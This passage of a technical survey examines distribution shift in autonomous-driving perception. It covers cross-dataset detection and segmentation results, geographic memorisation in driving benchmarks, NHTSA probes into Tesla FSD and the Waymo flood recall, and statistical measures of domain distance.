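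They conclude that car size is the dominant cause. That seems right for KITTI and Waymo. When a detector trained on KITTI is tested on Waymo, inserting true sizes closes 89% of the gap, and correcting only the mean size closes 56%. But the true-size test overstates the role of size, because it also removes size errors that a detector trained on the target dataset would make. On Argoverse, the KITTI detector with true sizes beat one trained on Argoverse. The strict IoU rule also turns modest size errors into misses. Much of this loss would probably disappear under nuScenes' centre-distance rule.

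*Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) cites this finding as a reason for handling trucks and pedestrians according to their size.

### 3D detection in 2025 and 2026

Lidar detectors also depend on absolute position. They normally receive each point as coordinates relative to the sensor, so they can learn where cars tend to be instead of what cars look like. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, replaced the coordinates with a description of local shape. For N neighbouring points pᵢ with mean μ, the main input is the covariance matrix

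C = (1/N) × the sum of (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

which records how the points spread out. Moving all the points by the same amount moves μ with them and leaves C unchanged. With an otherwise standard detector, this beat the best earlier methods by more than 21 mAP from Waymo to KITTI and by more than 12 from nuScenes to KITTI.

The gain from Waymo to nuScenes was small. A Waymo scan has about 160,000 points and a nuScenes scan about 25,000, and a detector trained on dense scans performs poorly on sparse ones. Transfer from sparse to dense scans is easier. Wang and colleagues had already found that detectors trained on nuScenes did fairly well on denser data, and suggested that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. Results for labelling individual lidar points also vary with the pair of datasets. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene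 Completion* (2026), networks transfer much better between Waymo and nuScenes than in pairs that include KITTI.

Camera detectors do worse. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors that find objects in 3D from a single front camera's video. Four are established multi-camera designs that the researchers retrained for one camera, and the fifth is their own. The table gives mAP after training on nuScenes, over three classes that all the datasets share.

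| Detector | nuScenes | Waymo | Lyft | ONCE (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 26.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Sparse4D v3 | 24.8 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Far3D | 28.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| BEVFormer v2 | 21.8 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| MAGneT-3D | 28.5 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 12.4 |

The established designs lost between 51% and 92% of their accuracy. One reason is that the datasets' cameras have different focal lengths. An object of height h at distance z appears f × h / z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. For the front camera, f is 1,266 in nuScenes and 2,059 in Waymo, so a car 1.5 m high and 40 m away is 47 pixels tall in nuScenes and 77 in Waymo. A network that has learned the nuScenes relation between size and distance would place the Waymo car at about 25 m. This 15 m error exceeds even the loosest nuScenes matching limit, which is 4 m.

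MAGneT-3D predicts distance divided by focal length, then multiplies by the camera's actual focal length. When Kotb and colleagues removed this scaling, the average score on the three unfamiliar datasets fell from 12.3 to 8.9, while the nuScenes score fell only from 28.5 to 27.5. So the scaling mostly helps with unfamiliar cameras.

A second cause is the field of view. StreamPETR starts its search from positions learned in training and fixed afterwards. On ONCE, labelled objects spanned 92° in front of the car, but StreamPETR's detections spanned only 73°, close to the nuScenes range. MAGneT-3D picks its starting positions from each image and covered 99°, but it still lost about half of its accuracy on Lyft and more than half on Waymo and ONCE.

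### Real fog, night, rain and snow

ACDC, the Swiss dataset of bad-weather and night images, uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so differing class lists don't confuse the comparison. Sakaridis and colleagues measured the mIoU on ACDC of networks trained on Cityscapes, and then of the same designs trained on ACDC.

| Network | Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
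| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |

HRNet trained on Cityscapes scores 80.4 there and 45 points lower on ACDC. Training on ACDC recovers about 40 of those points, so harder images could account for only about 5. Yu and colleagues found the opposite for detection at night, where the darkness itself caused most of the drop. The 40 points aren't all due to weather, though, because ACDC was also recorded in a different country with a different camera. The clear-weather partner images could be used to separate these effects, but the original release has labels only for the adverse ones.

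HRNet had enough capacity for both domains, scoring 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC when trained on the two datasets together. It was the best of four designs when they were trained on ACDC, but fell behind the much older DeepLabv2 when they were trained on Cityscapes. A Cityscapes leaderboard was therefore a poor guide to which network to use in fog.

Unlabelled target images were a weak substitute for labels. Of eight methods that adapt a network trained on Cityscapes using unlabelled ACDC images, the best raised DeepLabv2's score from 38.0 to 45.7. The same network trained on 100 labelled ACDC images scored 47.1.

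### Networks built on large pretrained vision models

These drops have since become much smaller. Recent networks take their image features from vision models pretrained on very large image collections, such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images. Developers often freeze the pretrained model and train only the parts around it on driving data.

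*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) presents such a network, SIFR, and lists results for earlier ones. GTA5 consists of video game images, and Mapillary consists of varied street photographs. REIN and SIFR include a large pretrained vision model, while RobustNet, a convolutional network, and HGFormer, a transformer, do not. None of the four was trained on labelled images from the target dataset.

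| Trained on → tested on | RobustNet (2021) | HGFormer (2023) | REIN (2024) | SIFR (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → BDD100K | 50.7 | 53.4 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| Cityscapes → Mapillary | 58.6 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 78.5 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC fog | 64.3 | 69.9 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC night | 24.3 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC rain | 56.0 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC snow | 49.8 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 75.3 |
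| GTA5 → Cityscapes | 36.6 | not listed | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| GTA5 → BDD100K | 35.2 | not listed | 60.4 | 62.5 |

Scores change most when the training data is simulated. Training on the video game instead of Cityscapes lowered RobustNet's score on BDD100K by 15.5 points and SIFR's by 5.1.

Pretraining accounts for most of the gain on BDD100K. When Bai and colleagues removed both of their new modules and kept the frozen models, the score was still 65.6. Pretraining accounts for less of the gain at night, where HGFormer had already reached 52.7 without such a model. CMFormer, another transformer of that generation, scored only 33.7 at night, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee the gain either.

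Night is still the largest weakness. SIFR scores 57.9 at night, which is 26 points below its score in fog and about 7 below HRNet's score after training on ACDC. The comparison with HRNet is rough because Bai and colleagues don't state which ACDC images they used. Label errors may explain some of the remaining loss on BDD100K. Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors in its pixel labels for adverse conditions, though images taken in those conditions make up only about 13% of that set.

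It is also unclear how unfamiliar the target images are. Collections as large as those behind CLIP and DINOv2 very probably contain streets at night and in snow, and may contain some of the test images. Bai and colleagues don't test for this. If a model saw thousands of snowy streets in pretraining, its snow score mainly shows the benefit of broad data and is weaker evidence of how it would handle something new. This may not matter to a developer who only needs a network that works in snow, but it matters for predicting accuracy, because a distance from Cityscapes to ACDC leaves out most of the data the network learned from. Testing on images recorded after the pretraining collection closed would rule out copies of the test images, though not similar scenes.

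### Driving scores at places the training drives passed

The opposite problem arises when a test meant to be unfamiliar covers places seen in training. Lilja and colleagues showed that online mapping scores fall by more than half when training and test streets don't overlap. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) looked for the same effect in end-to-end driving using NAVSIMv1, a benchmark that scores a planned four-second path from 0 to 100. A path that leaves the road generally scores zero. In the benchmark's standard split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene.

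They made a new split with separate regions for training and testing, and trained one version of each system on the original split and another on the new one. They then scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split scored higher by 6.1 points for DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar), 3.8 for LTF (cameras) and 3.4 for DrivoR (cameras). The gap was 1.5 points for Ego-MLP, which has no sensors and can't recognise a place. The figures for DiffusionDrive and LTF are averages over three training runs per split, while those for DrivoR and Ego-MLP come from single runs.

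To test whether memorizing places causes the gap, they divided the scenes into visited and unvisited. A scene counts as visited if a scene from the original training set lies within 5 m of it and their headings differ by at most 15°. This gives 6,769 visited and 1,172 unvisited scenes. The table shows how many points higher the original version scored than the new one, with 95% intervals.

| City | Visited | DiffusionDrive | LTF | DrivoR | Ego-MLP |
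|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | yes | 6.5 [5.0, 8.5] | 3.4 [0.8, 5.9] | 3.7 [2.1, 5.7] | −2.4 [−3.8, −1.2] |
| Singapore | no | 0.4 [−0.9, 1.8] | −3.7 [−6.3, −1.8] | −0.1 [−2.7, 1.9] | −1.6 [−4.5, 0.8] |
| Boston | yes | 3.7 [1.5, 6.0] | 5.5 [2.9, 8.4] | 4.0 [1.9, 6.3] | 1.3 [−1.0, 3.6] |
| Boston | no | −1.6 [−5.1, 1.7] | −2.1 [−6.9, 2.5] | 2.7 [−0.4, 6.8] | 4.8 [2.3, 7.3] |
| Pittsburgh | yes | 16.1 [11.2, 21.6] | 7.7 [4.8, 11.2] | 9.1 [5.3, 13.0] | 3.9 [2.0, 6.0] |
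| Pittsburgh | no | 2.7 [0.0, 5.1] | −1.0 [−6.3, 3.0] | 1.4 [−1.3, 5.2] | 5.3 [0.1, 12.3] |
| Las Vegas | yes | 3.8 [2.5, 5.1] | 4.4 [2.9, 6.3] | 1.9 [1.2, 2.8] | 2.7 [1.7, 3.7] |
| All four | yes | 6.9 [5.3, 8.7] | 5.0 [3.7, 6.2] | 4.0 [2.9, 5.2] | 1.6 [0.8, 2.5] |
| All four | no | 0.7 [−0.5, 1.9] | −2.8 [−4.8, −1.1] | 0.3 [−1.5, 1.8] | 0.8 [−1.4, 3.1] |

Las Vegas has only 41 unvisited scenes, too few for a useful figure. For the systems that use sensors, the advantage is largest within 2 m of a training drive and is consistent with zero beyond 5 m. Ego-MLP shows no such trend. A general difference in training quality would not fade over a few metres, so this pattern is strong evidence that the systems memorise places.

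These scores measure driving, and a path can be good even when perception is poor. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. With no view of the traffic ahead, DrivoR still scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras.

Poh and colleagues found direct effects on perception. When trained on the original split, DiffusionDrive mapped road that no camera could see about as well as visible road (IoU of 0.65 and 0.66). After training on the new split, its IoU was 0.48 for hidden road and 0.54 for visible road. On nuScenes, a geographic split cut the object detection score of another system, SparseDrive, from 41.8 to 32.8 mAP. This drop is evidence against the view that shared streets don't matter for object detection, although the new test scenes may simply be harder.

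Löwens and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about memory after they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Their benchmark, NAVSIMv2, includes artificial views rendered away from the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded NAVSIMv1 scenes, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. They didn't test DrivoR or the rendered views, so the disagreement is unresolved. Memory may help less once the car is off the remembered path. Removing a whole city also removes everything typical of it, so the matching rule is a cleaner test of memory for exact places.

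### Separating the confounders

A low score on a new dataset can mean that the network handles the data badly, that the data are hard for any network, or that the two datasets measure different things.

A detector can even score higher on a new dataset than on the one it was trained on, if the new one is easier. In Wang and colleagues' study, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 AP on nuScenes and 89.0 on Lyft in bird's-eye view, a drop of −15.6 points, because Lyft's denser lidar makes its cars easier to find. A detector trained on Lyft scored 90.2 there, so training on the wrong dataset lowered the score by only 1.2 points. This kind of comparison is fair only if both detectors have similar amounts of training data. Wang and colleagues had 3,712 training images from KITTI and at least 11,000 from each of the other datasets, which may be part of why the KITTI detector transferred worst.

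Datasets differ in which classes they label and where they draw the boundaries between them. nuScenes' detection benchmark has ten classes and Waymo has four, so Kotb and colleagues merged both sets into three classes. Merging can hide cases where a network confuses similar classes. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) instead keeps each training dataset's own detailed classes when testing on ParisLuco3D, a dataset made for comparisons across datasets.

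Another approach is to choose a task without classes. *UniFlow* (2025) covers networks that estimate how each lidar point moves between scans. Training them on three datasets together improved results by 35.2% on nuScenes and 5.1% on Waymo. In contrast, pooling datasets has tended to hurt lidar detection and point labelling. Conflicting labels are a plausible reason for the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

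Camera resolution can affect comparisons across datasets through the scoring rule. KITTI defines an easy car partly by its height in pixels, so the same car may count as easy in one camera's image and hard in another's. Wang and colleagues replaced the pixel limits with distances in metres.

Class balance affects average precision even if the network behaves identically. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms per 100 images. With 7.0 people per image, as in Cityscapes, it makes 560 correct detections and its precision is 98%. With 0.8 per image, as in KITTI, it makes 64 and its precision is 86%. Reporting recall and false alarms per image separately avoids this problem. The number of classes also affects mIoU. *OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.8 mIoU between two off-road datasets, but it uses only two classes, passable ground and everything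 else. That figure isn't comparable with a 19-class score.

Dividing a single dataset is the most direct way to remove differences in sensors and labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCF*, trained a camera and lidar detector on clear daytime scenes from Singapore and tested it on other parts of nuScenes. Its average error in estimating distance from images rose from 1.8 m to 2.3 m at night, 2.6 m in Boston and 3.0 m in rain. A different camera or labelling rule can't explain the increase. But without a second detector trained in Boston, the figures don't show whether Boston was unfamiliar or just harder.

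## Evidence from vehicles on the road

When a network fails on a benchmark, researchers can compare its output with the correct labels and rerun it with one thing changed. They can rarely do either after a crash on a public road. In the United States, outsiders learn about such crashes mostly from the files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Two of its recent cases involve difficult conditions for perception: Teslas in glare, fog and dust, and Waymo robotaxis on flooded roads.

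### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. At the same time, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the camera view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

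In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. This is the last stage before it closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with six more incidents under review.

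The alleged defect had also changed. In 2024 the agency alleged a failure of generalisation: FSD did not react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it alleged that the degradation detection system failed to recognise the problem and warn the driver. An FSD version that still failed to detect cars in fog could meet the newer standard if it warned the driver early enough.

NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers then revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, again with missing or late warnings. As NHTSA's wording is most naturally read, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path, or never detected it, in each of the additional crashes. The finding therefore doesn't establish that FSD missed a vehicle in all nine crashes.

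Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, but apparently would not have helped in the other six. In its closing summary of the first stage, NHTSA also mentions a "direct photon-counting" capability, which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the detector update, or on which vehicles.

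Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar in messages to Electrek's editor. He agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time and that adding ordinary radar to cameras made the combination less safe. The editor says suitable radars were available.

### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, which may be right but is a guess based on the title.

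NHTSA also asks Tesla why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" driver alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It wants Tesla to assess the accuracy of 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Another request covers changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. Raising the threshold at which a detector reports fog reduces false alarms, but the detector misses more real fog. The agency wants counts of both kinds of error and any trade-offs Tesla observed.

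Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and the data from individual crashes. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in mid-October, lists no outcome. By early December there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

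### Waymo's cars in flood water

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the software must choose a safe action itself. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Floodwater from a creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had been rescued from high water in the city on 4 April, and surveillance cameras in Austin recorded Waymo cars driving onto a flooded street and stalling.

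Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they may slow but not stop after detecting potentially impassable flood water on higher-speed roads. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". By Waymo's account, perception detected the hazard but the software selected the wrong action. TransFuser++ made the same kind of error at a blocked road in the *Fail2Drive* simulations.

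The word "potentially" is consistent with a perception error. A camera or lidar mainly measures the surface of the water, but whether a car can cross depends on the depth. If the software estimated 10 cm and the water was a metre deep, slowing down was a reasonable response to a bad estimate. If it had no estimate, the car should have stopped. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so a bad depth estimate can't be ruled out. The choice of action still seems a better-supported explanation, because even an uncertain detection of impassable water should be enough to stop a driverless car. This applies only to the 20 April incident, because the filing doesn't describe the others, and those cars may not have detected the water at all.

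On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on high-speed roads. This first fix doesn't show whether the fault lies in perception or in planning, because narrowing the operational design domain helps in either case. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that the final remedy was still under development on 11 May. Waymo said it was working on additional software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

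### When is distribution shift to blame?

A crash in fog is not necessarily a crash caused by distribution shift. An investigator would need to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Was the condition rare in the training data? The developer can count the training examples that show it. If there were plenty, the network failed on familiar data.
- Did the network's output fail? The investigator can compare the logged detections with the video from the car.
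- Did that output cause the behaviour? One way to check is to replay the crash in simulation with the missing vehicle added to the network's output. If the simulated car now brakes in time, the missed detection was a cause.

| | Tesla, nine crashes | Waymo, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Condition rare in training data? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Network's output failed? | Yes in some crashes, where FSD lost or never detected a vehicle | Apparently not, though the depth estimate is unknown |
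| Output caused the behaviour? | Probably in those crashes, but no published replay or log confirms it | No, on Waymo's account |

The contents of Tesla's training data are unknown, which is the largest gap in this evidence. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust relatively common in driving. Tesla has claimed that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or over 200 million miles a day. At that scale its cars must constantly drive into low sun, so glare is probably not rare in Tesla's recordings. It could still be rare in the training data, because engineers select only a small part of what a fleet records. Dust storms may well be rare in both the recordings and the training data.

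NHTSA asked Tesla how many training examples show fog, glare or dust. But the request covers only two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which appear to be versions of the degradation detector. Even a full public answer would not show how many such examples Tesla used to train the network that finds vehicles.

Failure to detect the vehicle ahead could plausibly have caused the Tesla crashes, since a car does not brake for a vehicle it has not detected. However, the drivers could also have braked, and NHTSA suspects that they may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene. The agency has asked for video and FSD's planned path in each crash, which would help distinguish perception errors from planning errors.

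The public evidence does not confirm distribution shift in either case. Some of the Tesla crashes involved a perception failure of unknown cause, and Waymo's April 20 incident looks mainly like a bad decision.

### Too little information, or information misread

When a network misses a car in a condition that was rare in training, more training data might not help, because the camera may not have captured enough information for any network to find the car.

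In a single foggy image, a network can miss one car despite having enough information to detect it, and another because the fog has removed that information. In the physical model behind Foggy Cityscapes, contrast falls with distance d as e^(−βd). For example, a thick fog might have β = 0.06 per metre, and a dark car might differ from its background in clear air by 200 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. At 50 m, about 5% of that contrast remains, or 10 steps. The car is faint, but the image still contains enough information for a network to detect it. At 100 m, the difference is half a step, too small for the image to record reliably, so no amount of foggy training data would let a network find the car in a single image.

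Seeing the car at 50 m may also be too late. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a vehicle braking at 7 m/s² needs 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 m to stop, not counting reaction time. Even a perfect perception network could not prevent a crash with a stationary car in this case unless the vehicle had already slowed down, so recognising the fog matters as well as finding objects in it.

Glare also limits what a camera can record. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, extra light doesn't change it, so the difference between a car and the bright sky behind it disappears. Tesla's photon-counting feature could help if information is lost between the sensor and the network, but not if the sensor is saturated. NHTSA has asked for test results and a technical description.

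To tell whether the images lacked the necessary information or the network failed to use it, a developer can show the original frames to people, or retrain the network on similar scenes and run it again. Experiments on datasets have found both problems. Training on ACDC recovered most of HRNet's lost accuracy, so the images contained most of the information it had missed. Training on night-time images recovered little for Yu and colleagues' detector, though a better network might have extracted more. More training data is a sensible remedy if the images contain the information; otherwise the car needs another sensor or needs to drive more slowly.

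The Tesla investigation probably focuses more on cases with too little information than on cases with unfamiliar data. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers can deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. It also asks for FSD's maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would show how much range FSD loses, but investigators would still need to examine the images to find out why, since too little information and unfamiliar data both shorten the range.

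### Missing reports, redactions and mileage

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes within one or five days of learning of them, depending on the crash. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 almost seven months later. In 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of many Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crash, including one of the four that prompted the low-visibility investigation (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*). These delays don't prove a violation, because the deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash.

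Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no driver complaints for EA26002, so the nine known crashes came from manufacturers' reports and the media.

Companies can also withhold details from the public. NHTSA lets Tesla submit a confidential version of its answers alongside a redacted one. Electrek (2026) reported in February that Tesla was redacting every description of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in the federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. Evidence that a system was engaged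 does not show whether it missed an object. Sometimes even engagement is uncertain. After a Tesla hit a police car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, the main evidence that FSD was on was the driver's statement.

People outside Tesla also don't know how far its cars drive on FSD in poor visibility. Nine crashes would mean one every 1.1 million miles if that distance were 10 million miles, or one every 11 million if it were 100 million. Across all conditions, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Poor visibility could therefore look several times more dangerous than average or about half as dangerous. The comparison is also rough because Tesla's figure includes only crashes in which an airbag deployed.

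NHTSA selected the nine crashes for their poor visibility, so they can't show on their own that poor visibility raises the risk of a crash. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather or visibility, so those figures would not be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog.

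## Measures of distance between two datasets

Outsiders don't have Tesla's training data, so they can't tell how it differs from the fog and glare in which its cars crashed. A developer who has both datasets can calculate a domain distance, a single number for how far apart they are. The calculation needs no labelled objects, so it costs much less than testing a network in the new domain. Most of the formulas come from statistics. Much of the recent work on applying them to images comes from researchers who build image generators and want to measure how closely generated images resemble real ones.

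### Choosing what to compare

Before picking a formula, the developer has to decide which numbers will represent each image or lidar scan. That choice determines which differences count.

Comparing raw pixels is the simplest way to measure the distance between two datasets, but it usually works badly. Two photographs of the same street taken a metre apart differ at almost every pixel, and in Michaelis and colleagues' corruption tests, the size of the pixel change was a poor predictor of lost accuracy.

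Descriptive tags are easier to interpret. A developer can tag each recording with its weather, time of day and type of road, then compare how common each tag is in the two datasets. The comparison uses the same terms as the operational design domain (ODD). But tags cover only what someone thought to record, and they stay the same when a new camera records the same route. Software can produce some tags automatically. In *GeoFidelity-Bench*, Tan (2026) ran a pixel-labelling network on street photographs and recorded the share of each image that fell into each of eight groups, including road, building and sky.

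A third option is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images. Networks tend to give similar embeddings to images with similar content. The network can be a general-purpose one such as DINOv2. Tan gathered existing daytime photographs of 112 street blocks in 25 cities and measured the cosine similarity of their DINOv2 embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.73 between photographs of the same block, 0.53 to 0.56 between different blocks in the same city, and about 0.20 between blocks in different cities. DINOv2 embeddings therefore depend strongly on place, even when lighting is roughly constant. This helps in finding unfamiliar streets, but a pedestrian detector may work equally well in front of buildings in Paris and Tokyo, even if the embeddings differ.

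The fourth option is to take the embeddings from the perception network under test. The distance then reflects only differences that appear in the network's features. If the network has learned to discard the colour of the sky, a change in sky colour doesn't increase the distance. But the network can also represent an unfamiliar object as a familiar one. If it gives riders of electric scooters nearly the same embedding as pedestrians, the distance stays small even though the network gets the riders wrong. The embeddings also change with every retraining, so developers can't compare distances across versions of the network.

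All four options describe only the inputs, and no distance between inputs can detect a pure concept shift, such as the difference in the correct lane between Boston and Singapore.

### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

All the formulas are illustrated with the same example, in which a developer reduces each image to its average brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Daytime brightness follows a normal distribution P with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and night-time brightness follows a normal distribution Q with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) sets out most of the measures that follow.

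If p and q are the probability densities of P and Q, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)) dx.

It is the average, over data from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable each value is under P than under Q. For two normal distributions this becomes

KL(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q / σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²) / (2σ_Q²) − 1/2.

From day to night, that gives 0.41 + 2.22 − 0.5 = 2.13, and from night to day, −0.41 + 5.63 − 0.5 = 4.72. The second figure is larger because a night image with a brightness of 0.1 lies five standard deviations below the daytime mean, which makes it almost impossible under the daytime distribution. The night-to-day figure is more relevant for a network trained by day and used at night, since it is large when the target domain contains data that were rare in training.

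To estimate KL from samples, the developer has to estimate the densities, such as by counting images in bins. This is easy with tags. If the training data are 90% dry, 8% rainy and 2% snowy, and the target domain is 60% dry, 20% rainy and 20% snowy, KL from target to training is 0.40. If the training data contain no snow, however, KL is infinite. Developers avoid this by adding a small count to every bin, but the result then depends on the count they choose. Binning is impractical with embeddings, because dividing each of just ten dimensions into ten bins produces ten billion cells.

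The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their mixture, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Day and night score 0.42, or 0.61 with base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1. Tan used the square root of JS to compare the shares of road, sky and buildings between sets of images. JS still requires density estimates, and it reaches its maximum as soon as two datasets stop overlapping, however far apart they are.

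### Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distance

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of the data below x. It is the largest gap between the two curves:

KS = max over x of |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|.

The cumulative distributions of brightness for day and night are furthest apart at 0.46. About 86% of night images are darker than that, compared with 8% of daytime images, so KS is 0.78. Estimating KS takes only sorting and counting, with no bins, but the data must be ordered along one dimension. With embeddings, a developer can compute a separate KS statistic for each dimension, though this misses changes in how the dimensions vary together. For example, if bright images used to have sharp edges and now have blurred ones, brightness and sharpness could each keep their old distributions.

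The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats one distribution as a heap of earth and asks how far the earth must travel to form the other:

W_p(P, Q) = (the minimum average of |x − y|^p)^(1/p),

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing data x from P with data y from Q. In one dimension, with equally many samples, the best pairing matches the darkest image with the darkest, the second darkest with the second darkest, and so on. For day and night, W₁ is 0.30, the difference between the means. Unlike JS, the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as two datasets move further apart.

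In many dimensions sorting no longer works, so a computer has to search for the best pairing. The estimate also needs far more samples. With n samples in d dimensions, its error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions a developer needs about a thousand times as many images to halve it. A developer can reduce the number needed by projecting the embeddings onto many random lines, calculating the distance along each line and averaging the results. *What FID Hides* (2026) lists a recent metric that uses this "sliced" version to need fewer samples.

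### Fréchet distance

Another way to make the calculation manageable is to treat both datasets as normal distributions. W₂ then has an exact formula, known as the Fréchet distance. For embeddings with means μ_P and μ_Q and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q, its square is

d² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension this reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)². For day and night it is 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925. Almost all of it comes from the difference in means. Papers usually report the square and call it the distance.

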